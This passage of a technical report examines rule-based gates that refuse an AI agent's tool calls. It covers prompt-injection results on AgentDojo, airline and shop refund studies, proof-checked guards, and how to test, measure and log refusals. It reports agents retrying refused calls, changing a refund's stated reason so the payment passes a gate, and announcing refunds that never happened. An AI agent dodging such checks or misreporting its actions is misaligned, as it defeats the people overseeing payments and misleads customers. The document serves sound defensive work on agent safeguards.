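The rules mostly block actions toward targets the user did not name, such as an account to pay or a person to message. So on AgentDojo, how much the gate interfered with legitimate tasks depended on where those tasks get their targets.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded: no gate | Gate | Ordinary tasks completed: no gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
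| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In banking, the user usually names the payee or has paid them before, and the rules allow the payment in either case. On Slack, a workplace chat service, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted. The agent finds the link by reading Bob's message, just as it would find an attacker's link, so the rule refuses both. Rewording the refusal can't fix this. The agent could ask the user to name the link, but the benchmark's users give one instruction and don't answer questions.

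The losses are statistically significant on Slack and office work but not on travel and banking. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote them, and for Slack, office work and travel they knew which attacks the rules would face. They also work for the company that built NOMOS and have not released its code. The attack figures therefore probably make the gate look better than it is, but neither point explains the loss of ordinary work on Slack.

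Accepting targets from trusted records might recover some of that work, but the records then need protection too. If a bank's rule accepts anyone in the transaction history, an attacker could qualify by sending the customer a small payment. The shop avoids most of this problem because it can send refunds to the original payment method, which the customer used before the conversation began.

### Guards checked by tests or by proof

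ToolGuard, which refused too many calls in Kang and colleagues' comparison, relies on tests instead of structural checks. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model assigns each policy statement to the tools it concerns and writes examples of requests that comply with it or violate it. The model turns the examples into tests, writes a guard in Python, and revises the code until all the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. One test simulates a flight with two free seats and checks that the guard refuses a booking for three people.

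The tests can miss wrong rules because they come from the same reading of the policy as the code. If the model misreads the policy as barring basic-economy passengers from upgrading, it will write a test that expects a refusal, and the faulty guard will pass it. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore also wrote 61 tests by hand. The best guards passed an average of 82% of these tests per tool when people had assigned the policy statements to tools, and 75% when a model had. They failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones.

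On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden, the guards raised the success rate for a single attempt from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks that succeeded in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%. These tasks don't show how often the guards would obstruct an ordinary customer. The paper lists the conversation as one of a guard's inputs, but Kang and colleagues report that the generated guards had no access to it.

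Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof. A model first lists ambiguities in the user's security request and resolves them, with the user's help if possible. It then writes a policy function in Python and revises it until the generated tests pass. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

{C_pre} p {C_post}

The proof must show that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

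Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof covers every possible input. But a model also writes the conditions, and the proof can't establish that they match the policy. Suppose the condition for the shop is "if the amount exceeds 200 and there is no approval, refuse". Nagini could prove that the gate meets this condition, but the agent could still refund 200 and then 150 without approval, because the condition checks each refund when it should check the total. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to validate the conditions.

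VeriGuard also calls a model at run time to extract the function's arguments from the agent's text, so the proof doesn't cover the whole check. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from about 52% to zero. The rate had already reached zero before the proof step was added, so these tests don't show that the proof prevented any attacks.

Formal methods don't remove the need to read the rules. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that combines verified plans with checks at run time. Formalising the policy for each benchmark took a few hours, and an audit of the results still revealed rules that misstated the policy and others that were missing.

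### A test procedure for the refund gate

The shop's gate is short enough to test by hand. Someone other than its author should work out the expected results from the written policy, without looking at the code. Otherwise the tests may repeat any mistake the author made in reading the policy.

**Boundary values and malformed input.** In the tests below, order 8841 cost 600 and arrived late. The fraud team has cleared it, and there are no earlier refunds or approvals unless the test adds them.

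| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 200.00 for late delivery | Paid |
| 200.01 for late delivery | Refused: no approval |
| 150.00 after a refund of 50.00 | Paid |
| 150.01 after a refund of 50.00 | Refused: no approval |
| 250 sent twice, with one approval for a total of 250 | Paid once, then refused: no approval for the new total |
| 600.01 with approval for that total | Refused: more than the price paid |
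| 50 with the reason "Late Delivery " | Paid |
| 50 with the reason "courtesy" | Refused: no approval |
| 0, −5, NaN, "1.250" as text, or no amount | Refused: invalid amount |
| 200 and 150 at the same moment | One paid, the other refused |
| No fraud check on record | Refused: the check could not run |

Each test should check the reason for a refusal and confirm that a simulated payment service received no request. Checking the reason exposes a fault in the gate as written. An invalid amount raises an error, which the wrapper treats as a technical fault. It then returns an instruction to retry once, though the same amount will fail again. The shop should catch this error separately and return an instruction to send an amount above zero.

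Breaking the gate on purpose is also a useful way to check the tests. If the developer changes `total > 200` to `total >= 200` and every test still passes, the tests don't cover the boundary.

For each reason the gate can refuse a call, a test should check that the agent can still reach an acceptable outcome using only its own tools. When the gate refuses a refund for lack of approval, the test calls `request_approval`, a simulated supervisor approves, and the same refund passes. When the order has a fraud flag, the acceptable outcome is a case in the fraud team's queue. These tests would fail if a new rule blocked `request_approval`, even if each rule looked correct alone. A few simulated conversations with the real model can then show whether the agent takes these steps after a refusal.

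**Replay.** The shop runs the new rule over past refund calls, using the records as they stood at the time of each call. Staff read the refusals and mark any where the customer was entitled to the money. They should also check that the rule refuses some refunds they know were wrong, because a rule that never refuses anything would otherwise pass the replay.

A new rule can evaluate live calls and log its decisions while the old gate still decides which calls to refuse. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this for an AWS service that counts how often a logged rule would have changed the outcome. The service compares each logged rule with the active rules but not with other logged rules, so two new rules that deadlock together could both look harmless.

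How long the trial should last depends on the shop's volume. With 9,800 good refund calls a year, a rule that wrongly refuses 0.5% of them makes about four false refusals a month, and the chance of seeing none in a month is under 2%. If the rule wrongly refuses only 0.05%, that chance is about two in three. A longer trial also lets through more wrong refunds that only the new rule would catch.

When staff are satisfied, they switch the rule on. In AWS's service, they can later switch it back to logging without deleting it. They should read its refusals closely for the first few weeks, because the agent now receives them and may respond in ways that neither the replay nor the log could show.

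## Measuring what refusals gain and cost

Once a rule is live, the shop needs to know how many wrong refunds the rule prevents and how many correct ones it delays or permanently blocks. The shop can't work out either number from a count of refusals alone, so it has to look at several measures together.

### What each measure can hide

| Measure | Definition | How it misleads on its own |
|---|---|---|
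| Forbidden calls executed | Calls that broke the policy and still ran | A gate that refuses everything gets a perfect zero |
| Firing rate | Share of calls, or of runs, with a refusal | A high rate may come from a weak model, a bad rule or an agent in a loop |
| Precision | Share of refusals that the policy supports | It ignores the wrong calls that passed |
| Recovery rate | Share of refused actions that later run properly | Some refused actions should never run |
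| Attempts per refused action | Refused calls divided by distinct refused actions | It also falls when agents give up sooner |
| Task success | Share of runs that end in the right state | Some of those runs may have broken the policy |
| pass^k | Chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed | It has the same blind spots as the success score behind it |

The firing rate is the easiest measure to misread. Sankar and colleagues' gate stopped 983 calls in the runs with bare denials. In the runs without a gate, at least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed something. Many of the stopped calls were repeats, and others would have failed anyway because they named tools the agent didn't have. Reporting all 983 as prevented violations could overstate the benefit about thirtyfold.

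Results also depend on whether refusals are counted per call or per evaluation. In one part of *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of payment authorisation, the policy denied all 9,385 transfer calls in 4,960 evaluations, because models often called the tool again after a denial. In other parts, 15 of the 172 evaluations with a denial also contained a successful payment, so a denial doesn't mean that no money moved during the evaluation. Without ordinary tasks for comparison, the 9,385 denials don't show whether the policy would let a legitimate payment through.

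Precision depends on the agent as well as the rule. With w again for the share of calls that are wrong, and c and f for the shares of wrong and good calls that the rule refuses,

precision = w · c / (w · c + (1 − w) · f)

In the shop's invented year, 120 of the rule's 169 refusals were correct, a precision of 71%. With the better model, precision fell to 11%, although the rule still refused 0.5% of good calls. The shop should also track the share of good calls refused, or it may think the rule has got worse when the model has improved.

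Recovery rates are hard to compare because each gate refuses different calls. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) counts a run as recovered if it finished without harm after a refusal. Three of its five defences had perfect recovery rates, but each refused something in only two or four runs, and those runs may have been easy to finish. For the other two, the rate was 4 of 8.

An agent can complete a task and still break policy. Of the 239 retail runs that Yu and colleagues counted as successful without a gate, 52 had broken the policy. Hashemi Rad and colleagues address the opposite problem, where an agent looks safe because it fails to help with legitimate tasks too. Their combined measure scales the credit for refusing an attacker by the agent's success on matching legitimate tasks. Neither of the two defences they tested improved this score consistently.

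Even counting forbidden calls requires a judgement about what the policy forbids. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 159 calls that their hand-written checker had already classified. The model and the checker agreed on 51.6%, about what chance would produce. Of the 77 disagreements, Yu and colleagues attributed 43 to different readings of the confirmation clause, 30 to the model getting recorded facts wrong, and 3 to errors in the checker. They left one unresolved. Anyone reporting a violation rate should therefore state how they interpreted the policy.

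### Success on every attempt

A shop serves each customer once, so an agent that handles a request correctly three times out of five is a problem even if its average looks acceptable. The measure pass^k captures this. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 5 trials has a pass^1 of 60%, a pass^2 of 3/10 and a pass^3 of 1/10. Its pass^4 is zero, because no set of four trials contains only successes. The similarly named pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

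### The airline experiment

Reddy and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether refusals can improve an agent's results. They wrote four gates by hand from the airline policy of τ²-bench. Then they ran all 50 airline tasks five times with the gates and five times without, using gpt-4o-mini as the agent and gpt-4.1 as the customer.

| | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
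| Without gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| With gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

Single-attempt success rose by 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds per task, and success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same gain. With five trials per task, pass^5 is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five. The number of such tasks rose from 4 to 13.

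A refusal can raise success by blocking an action that would leave the database in the wrong state. Without gates, 78% of the failures were silent errors in the database. Once the agent has cancelled a non-refundable booking, for example, the run can't easily reach the correct final state. If the gate refuses the cancellation, the database stays as it was and the agent can still do the right thing. Sometimes the right thing is to change nothing, and then the refusal alone can turn a failure into a success.

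The benchmark scores a run by replaying the agent's calls in a fresh environment. That environment has no gates, so a cancellation refused during the run could go through in the replay. Reddy and colleagues removed refused calls from the record before scoring. Anyone adding a gate to an existing benchmark should check for the same problem.

If the gates caused the gain, it should appear mainly on tasks where they refused something.

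| Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 with at least one refusal | 13.8% | 33.1% | 19.2 points |
| 24 with no refusal | 46.7% | 51.7% | 5.0 points |

The two groups add up to the overall result:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

The gates can't have caused the 5.0-point gain on tasks without refusals, because a gate that refuses nothing leaves the run unchanged. A gain of that size is well within chance. The sorting may also contribute, since a task joins this group only if the agent avoided refused calls in all five gated runs, which favours the gated side. The overall gain of 12.4 points is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on this sorting.

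### Which gates did the work

Reddy and colleagues compared each refused call with the benchmark's reference solution, counting the refusal as false if the solution makes that call and correct if it doesn't. The audit covers the four gates and a fifth candidate, for basic-economy bookings, that they left out of the main experiment. The right-hand column shows how single-attempt success changed when they removed each gate from the set of five.

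| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Precision | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered success. Across all five gates, 257 of 320 refusals (80%) were correct, but the baggage gate was nearly always wrong, so precision has to be calculated separately for each rule.

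The audit is approximate. Some refusals counted as correct may be wrong, because a call missing from the reference solution may still be permitted. With the gate that requires reading first, a refusal counted as wrong may have correctly blocked a change made too early, because the reference solution may make the same change after a lookup that the agent had skipped.

The measured effects of removing gates are probably noisy too. The passenger gate refused nine times, always correctly, yet success rose by 4 points when it was removed. If that test used 250 runs, like the main experiment, 4 points is ten runs, which is more than the gate's nine refusals.

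Averages conceal differences between tasks. In task 48, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs across several settings, while no ungated setup did so in more than 1 of 16. The gate checked the booking's actual state, so the false information did not affect its decision. In task 39, the agent repeatedly hit the gate and never succeeded. A firing rate would show that the gate was active in both tasks, but would not distinguish the success from the failure.

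The gates also did some harm. With the stronger gpt-5.2 as the agent, success fell on three tasks where gates fired. Reddy and colleagues conclude that gates tuned on one model may refuse too much with another.

### Where gates made no difference

Two further tests tried the explanation on tasks where it predicts no gain. On eight retail tasks from τ²-bench, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them. The drop is within chance, but Reddy and colleagues trace most of it to a bug. When the agent corrected a refused call, the gate refused the corrected version too, although the tool would have accepted it. A gate that only repeats a tool's own checks has no benefit to offset such mistakes.

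The other test used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. Reddy and colleagues added what they call a schema-existence gate, which never refused anything. The agent succeeded on 52.5% of tasks without the gate and 51.0% with it, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary when the gate does nothing.

The choice of tasks can also inflate a result. The same gates raised success by 30.0 points on eight airline tasks selected because they often trigger forbidden calls. A vendor could truthfully quote that number, but the shop should expect a gain in proportion to how often its own agent makes such calls.

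### How much weight the result can bear

The gain with gpt-4o-mini is well established for these 50 tasks. The evidence is weaker for gpt-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the test. The gain was again concentrated in the tasks with refusals, where successful runs rose from 30 of 90 to 60.

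Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks they had been working with. New seeds guard against lucky runs, but not against rules that happen to suit these tasks. A stronger test would freeze the gates and run them on unseen tasks. Yu and colleagues' independently built gate also improved results on the airline tasks. That result makes a fluke less likely but doesn't extend the finding to another domain.

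Each refusal in the experiment also came with a reason, so some of the gain may come from what the agent learned from that reason rather than from the refusal itself. A comparison with bare denials, like the one Sankar and colleagues made, would separate the two effects.

Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have had the same effect. Stronger wording probably wouldn't help in task 48, where the agent is wrong about the facts, but it might elsewhere. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) includes this comparison in its design. It tests an agent with a minimal prompt, one with six explicit rules added, and one with enforcement at the tool boundary. It also evaluates compliance separately from usefulness, because success on a task can't make up for a breach.

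### Tests on recent models

No one appears to have published a test of a gate like the shop's on the leading commercial models released since mid-2026. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, from August 2026, still used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The newest model in the main gate studies is probably Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model used by Sankar and colleagues.

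The closest evidence is about operating-system restrictions. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. In the strictest setting, the agents had no administrator rights, could write to only a few directories and could reach only approved websites. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so when they hit one they saw an ordinary system error, much like a bare denial.

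On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents gave up early in only 2.7% of runs, up from 2.4%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Nearly all the loss came from 32 tasks where the restrictions blocked the standard solution. On the other 50, the change could be due to chance.

Much of the cost of the restrictions would not have shown up in success rates alone. Over all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell 18.3 points, while its cost per task rose only 21%. On tasks that an agent completed both with and without restrictions, the restricted run used 26% more tokens on average. The shop should therefore measure cost per completed request as well as success rate.

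Counts of blocked actions mostly reflected how persistently agents retried. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit the limit on administrator rights, but this difference doesn't measure the rules' relative importance.

The scoring had to be fixed here too. In one task, the original test gave every restricted run zero because it looked for a tool in a directory the agents could no longer write to. When Davidovich and colleagues changed the test to accept the tool elsewhere, 80.6% of runs passed. A benchmark that accepts only the usual solution will count a permitted workaround as a failure and overstate how much a restriction lowers performance.

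### Comparing the main studies

Arrows run from no enforcement to enforcement.

| Study | Models | Source of the rules | Forbidden calls executed | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini | Written by hand | Not reported | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-5.2 | The same rules | Not reported | 61.2% → 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues (NOMOS) | Gemma 4 26B | Compiled by a model, checked by a program | Airline: 66.3% → 2.6% of changes; retail: 30.8% → 6.9% | Airline: 39.2% → 47.6%; retail: 52.4% → 50.2% |
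| Sankar and colleagues (LeanGuard) | Five Qwen models | Drafted by a model, corrected by hand | At least 33 → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% with feedback |
| Anand and colleagues (MENTOR) | Six models; GPT-5.4 mini shown | Formalised by Claude Opus 5 | Not reported | Office IT, pass^5: 62% → 77% |
| Davidovich and colleagues | 12 recent models | Operating-system restrictions | Not reported | 72.5% → 65.1% |

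The table doesn't rank the systems, because LeanGuard's zero and NOMOS's 2.6% measure different things. Sankar and colleagues count a call as forbidden if LeanGuard's own policy denies it, so a working gate must reach zero. Yu and colleagues count NOMOS's violations with separate hand-written rules, which can expose gaps in the gate. LeanGuard might also have some violations if they were counted with someone else's rules.

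The success figures depend on how much damage the ungated agent did. Gates had much more to correct when gpt-4o-mini worked with permissive airline tools than when Sankar and colleagues' agents already succeeded in 72.7% of runs across three domains. MENTOR's figure requires five successes in a row and a compliant procedure, which is a harder test than a single correct final state. MENTOR also combines refusals with suggested next steps. The airline tests differ too, since Reddy and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used 50 tasks while Anand and colleagues adapted 44.

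Ranking the gates fairly would require testing each one with the same agent, tasks, simulated customers and independent checker. Until someone does that, each row is best read as a before-and-after result for its own setup.

### What the shop should log

The shop can make its own before-and-after comparison if the wrapper logs allowed calls as well as refused ones. A record for order 8841 could look like this:

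```
run, order:        5102, 8841
call:              issue_refund, 250, "late delivery"
state read:        refunded 0, no approval, delivered 14 days late
verdict:           refused by approval_for_total
versions:          rule 7, message 3, prompt 12, model B
earlier refusal:   none
tokens, time:      added when the run ends
outcome:           supervisor approved, 250 paid
staff review:      refusal correct
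```

The version numbers let the shop connect a change in the figures to a change in the system. The review has its own field because the outcome doesn't show whether the refusal was right. This refund needed approval under the policy, so refusing it was correct even though the supervisor then approved it.

Staff can't find the wrong calls that passed by looking at refusals, so they also need to read a random sample of allowed refunds. In the invented year, 80 of the 9,831 allowed refunds were wrong, and a sample of 500 would contain about four of them. Staff need to read all the payments made after the agent was refused and changed its reason.

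With the shop's costs, a rule pays for itself when its precision exceeds 5.7%, the same threshold that applied to failing closed. With the better model, the rule's 11% precision would still exceed that threshold, but a rule as imprecise as Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate would fall below it.

The rule refuses only about 14 calls a month, so a single high month may be due to chance, which alone would produce 20 or more refusals in roughly one month out of 13. To detect reliably whether a new message raises recoveries from 50% to 65%, the shop would need about 170 refusals with each message, or two years of traffic. It should compare messages in simulated conversations instead, and avoid changing the rule, message and model at the same time.

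| Reading | What to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff find that one rule often refuses permitted calls | The rule against the written policy | The rule, which goes back to logging only until it is fixed |
| Supervisors approve almost every request from one rule | Whether the requirement still prevents enough loss | The policy's limit, then the rule |
| Refusals are correct, but agents keep repeating the call | Whether a person could finish the job with the agent's tools | The message if so, otherwise the rule or the tools |
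| Agents recover, but the same refusal occurs in many conversations | Whether the prompt states the requirement clearly | The prompt, then the model if that doesn't help |
| Refusals rise after a model update | Both models on the same simulated requests | The model or its prompt |
| Payments pass after the agent changes the reason | The conversations behind them | The rule, so that it looks for evidence, and any message that reveals a passing label |
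| Agents announce refunds that never happened | Final messages against payment records | The model, with a fixed closing message in the meantime |
| Refusals stop altogether | Whether a forbidden test call still gets refused | The wrapper if the call passes |

If refusals suddenly stop, a new model may have learned the policy, or a software update may have disconnected the gate. The shop could find out which by submitting a daily test refund that the gate should refuse, using a simulated payment service.
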